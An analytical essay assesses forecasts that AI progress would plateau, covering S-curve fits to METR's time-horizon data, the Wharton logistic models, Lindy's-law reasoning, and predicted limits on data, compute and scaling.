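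A list of failed ceilings also doesn't show how accurate it would have been to assume that the trend would continue, which is the usual alternative. That assumption can fail too, as it did when Vallin and Meslé extended the trends of the previous ten years and projected that South Korean women would match Japanese women in life expectancy in 2018. That year, South Korean women's life expectancy was still more than a year lower.

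Comparing both kinds of forecast for the same quantity is more informative. In 1997 Japan's population institute forecast a life expectancy of 82.95 years for both sexes in 2050. In 2000 Shripad Tuljapurkar and colleagues extended the fall in Japanese death rates since 1950 and got 90.91 years for 2050, with a 90 per cent range of 87.64 to 94.18. Vaupel and Rau later gave Japan's life expectancy as 83.31 years, which passed the institute's figure nearly four decades early. Japan's estimated life expectancy in 2021 was 85.2 years. At the average pace of increase since 1990, it would reach about 90.6 years in 2050. Even at 0.15 years per year, it would reach about 89.5, still inside Tuljapurkar's range.

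## Forecasting a plateau by fitting a curve

Dublin and Olshansky calculated their ceilings on life expectancy from the death rates and diseases that medicine might reduce. A forecaster with no such theory can instead fit the measurements with a curve that levels off, and use that level as the ceiling. Early in 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did this with the best-known record of AI progress and concluded that a plateau might be near. New models soon passed the ceiling of their simplest curve, while a more complicated version took longer to test.

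### Why early data barely constrain a ceiling

The usual choice is the logistic curve, a type of S-curve:

*h*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed of growth, and *t*₀ is the inflection point, when growth is fastest. At *t*₀ the exponential term equals 1, so *h* is half of *L*. Anyone who claims that a logistic trend has passed its inflection point is therefore also claiming that it can't reach twice its present value.

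Long before the inflection point, the exponential term is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and the formula reduces to *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)), ordinary exponential growth. During this period, the curve stays almost the same if the inflection point moves one doubling time later for each doubling of the ceiling. The table compares a quantity that doubles every year without limit with two logistic curves that start out growing at the same rate.

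| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five years the two logistic curves differ by 3 per cent, although one ceiling is a thousand times the other. Even in year 10, when the lower curve has just passed its inflection point, it is only a factor of two below the exponential. If each measurement can be wrong by a factor of two, a single measurement at that point can't show which curve is right. The difference is obvious a few years later, but that is too late for the forecast to be useful.

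### S-curves in industry

Richard Foster, a director of the consulting firm McKinsey, made S-curves popular among managers with his book *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). He plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into it. The curve is S-shaped because progress is slow while engineers learn the basics, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears a physical limit. Foster advised firms to work out the limit and move to a successor before reaching it. One of his examples was tyre cord, where DuPont kept investing in nylon while its rival Celanese backed polyester, which had more room to improve.

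Foster's curve plots performance against effort, so it doesn't predict the date of a plateau. Performance plotted against time can also flatten because firms stop spending, as Henderson warned.

Clayton Christensen tested the idea on disk drives in a pair of papers, *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Individual components, such as the heads that read and write data, did follow S-curves. But the curves flattened at different levels in different firms, and some firms got far more out of an established component than others. A manager who fitted a curve to one firm's results could therefore have mistaken that firm's limit for the technology's. Henderson noted that forecasts of such limits could also be self-fulfilling. Firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones.

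In a broader test, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis followed 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, display monitors, desktop printers and data transfer. Their data did not support a single S-curve as the normal path. Performance typically rose in irregular steps, with long flat periods followed by sharp jumps. This makes curve-fitting less reliable, because data that end during a flat period look like the top of an S-curve even if a jump is about to follow. The sample is small and the markets are related, but the results are enough to show that forecasters need evidence for assuming an S-curve.

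### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, not the time the model takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and sets each task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.

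Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR assumes that its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

and finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The number *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*β*). If *β* is 0.6, for example, the 80 per cent horizon is only about a tenth of the 50 per cent horizon. This formula is also a logistic curve, in the logarithm of task length, but it describes one model's results at one time and implies nothing about whether later models will improve.

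METR plots the logarithm of each record-holding model's horizon against its release date, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. In its original paper of March 2025, METR reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The line accounted for 98 per cent of the variation (*R*² = 0.98). Linear growth in the horizon itself and hyperbolic growth, which is faster than any exponential, both fitted much worse.

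METR gives two reasons for not using a logistic curve. The first is that growth had shown no sign of slowing. The second is that small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings when the curve is fitted only to the early part of the growth. This second reason is correct, as the table above shows, but it is also a reason to be less confident in any long extrapolation, because the same data can't show that the ceiling is far away.

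### The Wharton curves

METR had said that a logistic fit put the inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), a University of Pennsylvania preprint dated 9 February 2026, challenged that conclusion. It fitted a logistic curve to METR's newer data, which covered 15 record-holding models from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint.

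They also proposed a model with two components. The first is the ability of the base language model, which grows with data and size. The second is reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In this model, a system's horizon is

*h* = *γ*₁ × *base* × (1 + *γ*₂ × *reasoning*)

where *γ*₁ and *γ*₂ are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each component follows its own logistic curve. The fit put the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, progress looked exponential because reasoning took off just as base ability was levelling out.

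Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this. If performance is the product of *k* identical logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points, it first grows like e^(*kx*), where *x* is time. The exponential growth rate then drops by about one each time a component levels off. With two components, it falls from 2 to 1 and then to 0, and growth stops after the last inflection point.

The theorem holds only for a fixed number of components, so a new one as important as reasoning was would start the growth again. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model builds in a plateau unless there is another breakthrough, and that judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the field. The forecast therefore depends on whether a breakthrough will come, which the curve can't show.

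To compare the models, they calculated how far each one's horizons were from METR's estimates, squared the differences and took the average.

| Model | What the fitting method optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | Squared error in the horizon | 27 |
| Two components, each logistic | Probability of the observed successes and failures | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
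| Two components, each a flexible spline | Probability of the observed successes and failures | 512 |
| Two components, each exponential | Probability of the observed successes and failures | 2,875 |

The single logistic curve appears to fit about twelve times as well as METR's exponential, but it has a large advantage because it is the only curve fitted by minimising the error that the table reports. The two-component exponential model in the last row shows how much this matters. It can imitate a single exponential by making *γ*₂ very small, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's line. Its error is more than eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to a different target.

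Squaring errors in minutes also gives the early models almost no weight. A curve that puts GPT-4's horizon at 9 minutes instead of about 4 is off by more than a factor of two, while one that puts GPT-5's at 142 minutes instead of 137 is off by less than 4 per cent, yet each error adds 25 to the total. The fit therefore depends mostly on the few latest models, and the middle of an S-curve can easily match a short run of points. METR's use of logarithms gives equal percentage errors equal weight, which suits a quantity that has grown from seconds to hours.

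Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that the comparison between models was not fair because the fitting methods differed, and that they had tested every model on the data used to fit it because 15 points were too few to hold any back. Their models also had more parameters than METR's. They called continued exponential growth plausible and presented the plateau as an alternative that deserved equal consideration. The paper later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says the aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to produce a rigorous forecast.

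### The single curve after February 2026

The single curve's ceiling is twice its value on 6 June 2025, and the published error limits how high that value can be. A mean squared error of 27 across 15 models means a total squared error of about 411, so the curve can't miss any one model by more than about 20 minutes. METR estimated 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The curve could therefore have been no higher than about 2 hours 37 minutes that August, and it was lower in June, so its ceiling has to be below 5 hours 15 minutes.

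METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the preprint's date, and corrected the estimate in March to 11 hours 59 minutes. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranked the Wharton paper first in his list of wrongly predicted plateaus, ahead of the solar projections.

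Alexander's verdict is fair for the single curve, although the evidence is less precise than the figures suggest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its lower end is just below the curve's maximum. METR (2026) had also enlarged its set of tasks in January, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but GPT-5's rose to about three hours. Raising the curve's maximum in the same proportion would still leave it far below 16 hours. Opus 4.6 alone gave good reason to reject the curve, and Mythos Preview made it very hard to defend.

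### Why the measurements become unreliable above 16 hours

METR warned on its chart in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. A test can locate a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to half, only if it includes some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The set had about 230 tasks. The shortest took a person one second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so few tasks were left to locate its horizon. Above the range the tasks cover, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve that METR chose.

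METR (2026) showed in March that a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. An analyst took the results for Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Under METR's formula, failure on a very short task is extremely unlikely, so a few such failures make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross the 50 per cent line at a longer task length. Removing them allowed a steeper curve, which lowered the 50 per cent horizon and raised the 80 per cent one.

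The analyst then replaced the formula with about ten alternatives. One gave every model the same slope, another allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest task, and others used curves with different tails or assumed no particular formula. To compare them, the analyst left out one family of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each curve predicted the missing results. The version with a common slope did best, and several others, including METR's own, did about equally well as one another. Even for one model on tasks METR had already run, the data weren't enough to determine the curve's shape. The reasonable alternatives gave 50 per cent horizons for Opus 4.6 that differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80 per cent horizons that differed by a factor of two.

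The choice of tasks mattered as much. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10 per cent. Nearly all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and the previous model never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably genuine.

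Estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks that look longest are likely to be those whose times came out too high by chance, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. One correction reduced these horizons by about 30 per cent, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

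The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If every task is half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves and the line on a logarithmic chart moves down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. One possible cause, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people.

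### The two-part model after July 2026

The results from early 2026 could not distinguish the two-part model from METR's original trend, because the two gave similar projections until about 3 July 2026, and both were too low. Had GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes doubled every seven months, it would have been about four hours by February and less than six by May. The measured values were 12 hours and at least 16. METR's exponential had the right general shape but rose too slowly.

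The two-part model forecasts a plateau after July. By definition, its reasoning component reaches half its maximum on 6 June 2026. The base component passed its inflection point in 2024, so it is already above half its maximum. Neither factor in the formula can more than double after that June date, so the horizon must stay below four times its June value. That value is about six hours on the seven-month trend, which puts the ceiling below roughly 25 hours.

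METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly, and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a new set with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which some abilities continued to grow exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

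A working week is about 40 hours, well above the 25 that the two-part model seems to allow. If the figure is right, this forecast has failed as well. The evidence against it is weaker than the evidence against the single curve, because the 40 hours come from a retelling of another outlet's report, and many of the longest tasks have only estimated human times. But nothing in the update suggests that growth stopped in the summer, and other evidence points to faster progress. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

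The update also included tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are failures as of November 2026, and they are little evidence for or against a plateau. But they suggest that a horizon measured on tasks with checkable answers may not apply to work without them. Developers can use automatic checks to train models by trial and error, which is harder when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

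### The argument from a trend's age

In his May 2026 essay, Alexander accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when. He thinks the best forecast comes from understanding the process, as when an epidemiologist knows how many people are left to infect. For someone who knows nothing about the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will last about as long again as it already has.

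He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and puts the chance that it ends within another two years at 22 per cent. The calculation assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The trend ends within two years only if its total life is nine years or less, and so only if at least seven ninths of it have passed. The chance of that is

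1 − 7/9 = 2/9 ≈ 22 per cent

A trend that has lasted *T* years has a *t*/(*T* + *t*) chance of ending within the next *t* years. This chance is one half when *t* = *T*, so the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is seven more years. Alexander also calls seven years the average, but under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long.

The answer depends on which trend is used. Alexander mentions that AI has improved dramatically since 2017, and a trend that began then has an 18 per cent chance of ending within two years under Lindy's law. The Wharton paper attributes recent progress to trained reasoning, which began in September 2024 and was 20 months old when Alexander wrote. That gives this trend about a 55 per cent chance of ending within two years. Lindy's law doesn't determine which starting date is right, so choosing one requires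 the kind of knowledge the law was supposed to replace.

The formula's assumption that the trend is observed at a random moment is also doubtful. People tend to ask whether a trend will end when it has become spectacular or when they have seen a reason for it to slow. Processor clock speeds had been rising for about thirty years when they nearly stopped in the mid-2000s. The formula would have given a 6 per cent chance of the rise ending within two years, but an engineer who knew how leakage depends on voltage had good reason to estimate a much higher chance. One case doesn't refute a probability, but this one shows how quickly a known mechanism should override the formula's estimate.

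The age of a trend also doesn't measure what continuing it would require. Seven more years of doubling every seven months would be 12 doublings, which would multiply the horizon by about 4,000. It would grow from 16 hours to about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty years of full-time work. That may happen, but the first seven years of growth are weak evidence for it, because the later doublings may need far more computing power and money than the earlier ones did.

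Alexander is right that someone who says AI will not reach a given level needs either a model of what will stop it or a reason to expect an unexplained trend to end unusually soon. The claim that all exponentials become S-curves provides neither. But the formula doesn't justify a confident forecast of continued growth either. It gives a 22 per cent chance that the trend will end within two years, which is high enough for anyone planning around continued growth to take seriously.

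### Time horizons on real work

All of these forecasts concern METR's tasks, and critics question what those tasks show about ordinary work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself listed between the two. A computer can score every answer, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that success half the time is a low standard and that METR's chart covers only software. METR agrees that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It says its human completion times are like those of a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels.

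By late 2026, AI companies had begun to publish data on their own staff's work. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice. He put the 80 per cent success horizon on real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's 80 per cent horizon for Mythos Preview was about four hours. Extending METR's measure to the newest models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, gave horizons 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

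Part of this difference comes from how people measure task length. Naam notes that an expert who already knows the code may need only a tenth of the time that METR's contractors take. That leaves a factor of three or four, which the messiness of real work could explain. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, and even a hundredfold gap amounts to fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more important. He reports that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either an extension of METR's trend or AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, would imply.

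OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives enough data for a rough check over a longer period. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting each group at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) and applying METR's formula gives the following horizons.

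| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 18 months |

The same data support both sides, because the 50 per cent horizon grew almost as fast as METR's while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. Success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which made the fitted curve less steep. The 80 per cent figures are less reliable because they are extrapolations to tasks much shorter than any in these two groups. METR expects horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds, as they have on its own tasks. OpenAI's data suggest this may not hold for real work, where a model can get better at hard tasks and still fail at many easy ones.

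These success rates also depend on what researchers ask the agents to do. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in the tasks researchers delegate might explain part of the improvement. People who trust an agent more may also give it harder work, which would lower its success rate and hide some of the improvement.

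Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work or assume that reliable performance will improve as fast as performance at 50 per cent. But it doesn't support a forecast of a plateau. Success rates at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months on the shorter tasks and rose even faster on the longer ones, and the 80 per cent horizon is also rising, though slowly.

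## Forecasts that AI would run short of data, computing power or returns

The Wharton researchers built a plateau into their curves without naming a resource that AI would run out of. Other forecasters estimated how much text, computing power or money further progress would need, compared that with the supply, and concluded that progress would slow down or stop. Each calculation applies only to a particular way of building AI, because another way may need less of the scarce resource. Most of these forecasts assumed scaling, which means improving a model by adding parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training data and computation.

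### The MATH benchmark

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A computer-science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored 40 per cent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 per cent. The best language model tested scored 6.9 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40 per cent if accuracy kept rising by the same amount with every tenfold increase in parameters.

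Extrapolating from the scores of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the same estimate. A version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 6.9, a gain of about 1.3 points per tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, another 33 points would take about 26 more tenfold increases, to roughly 10^35 parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and wrote that progress would probably need new algorithms.

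In June 2022 Google announced Minerva, a version of its language model PaLM with extra training on mathematics. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues (2022) compared the two models in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. Both models received four worked examples before each problem and wrote out their steps. In the last column, Minerva attempted each problem many times and gave its most common answer.

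| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Size alone achieved little, since the largest PaLM scored under 9 per cent. Extra training on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages almost quadrupled that score. Google had processed this text to keep the formulas that ordinary cleaning removes. Voting added another 17 percentage points. Even the middle-sized Minerva passed 40 per cent, with about a trillion trillionth of the estimated number of parameters.

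Minerva therefore got past the limit without relying on scaling alone, so its success did not show that plain scaling would have worked. PaLM gained about 4 points per tenfold increase in size, and on that trend 40 per cent would still take more than 10^19 parameters. But this second estimate is smaller than the first by a factor of more than 10^15, which shows how little a straight line through a few scores near zero can establish. Hendrycks and colleagues had also seen an early sign that extra training could make up for size. When they trained the smallest GPT-2 further on mathematical exercises, it did about as well as a model 130 times its size.

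Few people expected the change to come so soon. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's creators, offered prize money to professional forecasters for predicting the best MATH score on future dates. They predicted 12.7 per cent for the end of June 2022 and about 50 per cent for 2025. Minerva reached about 50 per cent in that same week of June 2022. The forecasters had expected methods to improve, but by much less than they did.

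### The computing cost of further gains

Neil Thompson and colleagues (2020) made a broader argument about the computation needed to reduce error in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. In statistics, dividing an error by *k* typically takes *k*² times as much data. Neural networks work best when the number of parameters grows along with the data, and training computation is roughly proportional to the product of the two. Dividing the error by *k* should therefore take at least *k*⁴ times as much computation, or at least 16 times as much to halve it.

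Actual progress had required much more computation. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs, computation had grown with about the ninth power of the improvement, so halving the error rate took about 500 times as much. In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson and colleagues extended this trend to an error rate of 5 per cent, which the field would reach in 2025 if progress continued at its past rate. They estimated that training such a system would cost about $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They concluded that progress "along current lines" was becoming unsustainable and that the field would need far more efficient methods.

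Nobody has built the $100 billion image recogniser, and the best published ImageNet systems still get about 9 per cent wrong. But the 5 per cent error target was faulty, so the failure to reach it doesn't show that the forecast was right. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6 per cent of the test images were mislabelled, which means a system that identified every photograph correctly would still have missed the target.

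Language models have steeply falling returns too. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss is about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the loss to about 1.81. Scaling can't bring the loss below 1.69, so the hundredfold increase removes about half of the loss above that limit. But the formula doesn't show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability.

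Developers kept paying for more computation and also got more out of each unit. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better methods had halved the computation needed to reach a given loss about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 180 in five years. This is consistent with the claim by Thompson and colleagues, who had said that progress would need such gains, not that it would stop.

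It is less clear whether the money will last. Morgan Stanley projected that spending on AI data centres would reach $2.9 trillion by 2028 (Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But a Stanford expert panel concluded in November 2026 that "AI is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*). If investors pulled back before revenue caught up with spending, progress could slow for lack of money, as it did for the jet speed record.

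### When public text runs out

Language models learn mainly from text that people have written, and the supply is limited. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated when developers would have used all of it. In both versions, they estimated the stock of text, projected the growth of training sets, and calculated when the training sets would be as large as the stock.

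| Version | Text counted | Estimated stock | When developers would use it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | High-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers | About 5 to 17 trillion words | Probably before 2026 |
| 2022 | All text, including low-quality text | About 70 trillion to 70 quadrillion words | 2030 to 2050 |
| 2024 | Public text, adjusted for quality and repeated use | About 300 trillion tokens (100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) | 2026 to 2032, most likely 2028 |

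The revised date can be roughly checked against the Llama 3 models, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The estimated stock is 20 times as large, so a training set that grows 2.5-fold each year would reach it in a little over three years.

Two findings about training account for most of the delay. In 2022, good models seemed to need text from carefully chosen sources. Researchers then found that ordinary web pages worked about as well once the worst were filtered out, which greatly enlarged the usable stock. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) showed that training on the same text up to four times is almost as good as having four times as much new text. The benefit fades with further repetition and eventually disappears.

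Developers have also found text that the early estimates left out, and have generated new text. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as it used for the previous generation. To expand the training data, it used one AI model to extract text from scanned documents and others to write textbooks, exercises and computer code.

Researchers disagree about whether models can keep learning from text that models wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Nature* that when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output, rare kinds of content disappear and the text eventually turns into nonsense, which they called model collapse. In their main experiments, they replaced most or all of the human text with each generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that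 collapse did not occur when they kept the original data and added the new text to it. This is closer to practice, because developers have no reason to throw the human text away. The result shows that artificial text need not do harm, but not that it can replace an endless supply of new human text.

The 2026 date passed without a halt in progress, and 2028 is still to come. Villalobos and colleagues predicted when training data would run out, not when progress would stop. They wrote in 2024 that artificial data, learning from other kinds of data and more efficient training might allow progress to continue afterwards.

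### The "wall" debate

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in the magazine *Nautilus* in March 2022. He argued that deep learning was unreliable wherever mistakes mattered. He disputed the belief that larger models would fix this, saying that the measures that improved with size did not capture real understanding. He also wrote that the regularities behind scaling were observations, like Moore's law, and might not last. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic AI.

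Reports in November 2024 seemed to prove him right. Parmy Olson summarised them in a Bloomberg column, published in Bulgarian as *Забавянето на развитието на AI може да е добра новина за мнозина* ("The slowdown in AI's development may be good news for many"). According to the reports, OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was not much better than GPT-4 at programming, Google was making only gradual improvements to Gemini, and Anthropic was late with a new Claude. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done much to popularise scaling, told Reuters the 2010s had been the age of scaling and researchers were now back in an age of discovery. At a conference that December, he said pre-training as people knew it would end because there is only one internet.

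Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Sutskever predicted the end of this one method, and in the same talk he named possible successors, including synthetic data and using more computation when a model answers.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, it scored 36.7 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-4o. More pre-training had still helped considerably, but o3-mini, a much cheaper model that OpenAI had trained to reason, scored 87.3 per cent. Larger pre-training runs disappointed partly because developers had found that spending the same money on training models to reason improved them more.

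That alternative was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The problems need checkable answers but not human-written solutions, so this method relies much less on the supply of text. Models trained this way write much longer chains of reasoning, and they are more accurate when allowed to reason at greater length.

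In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the results of training a pre-trained model with only reinforcement learning and no human examples of reasoning. The average AIME score of the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. The number of parameters and the pre-training text stayed the same, so neither can explain the gain. In the terms of the first section, reinforcement learning bypassed whatever limit pre-training was approaching.

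Reinforcement learning also has diminishing returns. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation, so each equal gain took several times as much computation as the last. Developers could manage the early increases because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of their computation. If it uses 1 per cent of a developer's computation, it can grow a hundredfold before it equals the original total. After that it can grow only as fast as the total does. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, forecast on this basis that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is sound if nothing else improves. As of November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in the broad measures described below, though the forecast also covers 2027.

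Talk of a wall revived when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Landymore recalls that it made only marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor and that many users liked talking to it less. Google's Gemini 3 restored some confidence in November, by Landymore's account. The disappointment with GPT-5 was weak evidence about the limits of pre-training, because Epoch estimated that the model had used less training computation than GPT-4.5. People were also comparing it with o3, a reasoning model released four months earlier, so a small gain was to be expected. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told *The Guardian* that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", but he considered it unlikely.

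### Marcus's reply

Commenting on METR's chart in May 2026, Marcus wrote that his 2022 essay was about the limits of pure scaling. He attributed much of the recent progress to symbolic additions such as code interpreters (programs that run the code a model writes), automatic verification and the software around the model. He said this vindicated neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks and symbolic methods he had recommended.

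His original text partly supports this. Scaling was one of the main things he criticized in it, and he proposed hybrids as the way forward. He counted DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. By the same standard, a language model that writes a program and runs it is also a hybrid.

But the essay, as its title indicates, criticised deep learning in general, not only scaling. Its claim about scaling was also more immediate than the reply suggests. Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning", and said that larger models were faltering in reasoning, truthfulness and common sense. A year later GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on a set of school arithmetic problems on which GPT-3.5 had scored 57. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's results on exams came mainly from pre-training. The word "may" keeps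 Marcus's sentence from being false, but in March 2022 scaling could still improve models considerably.

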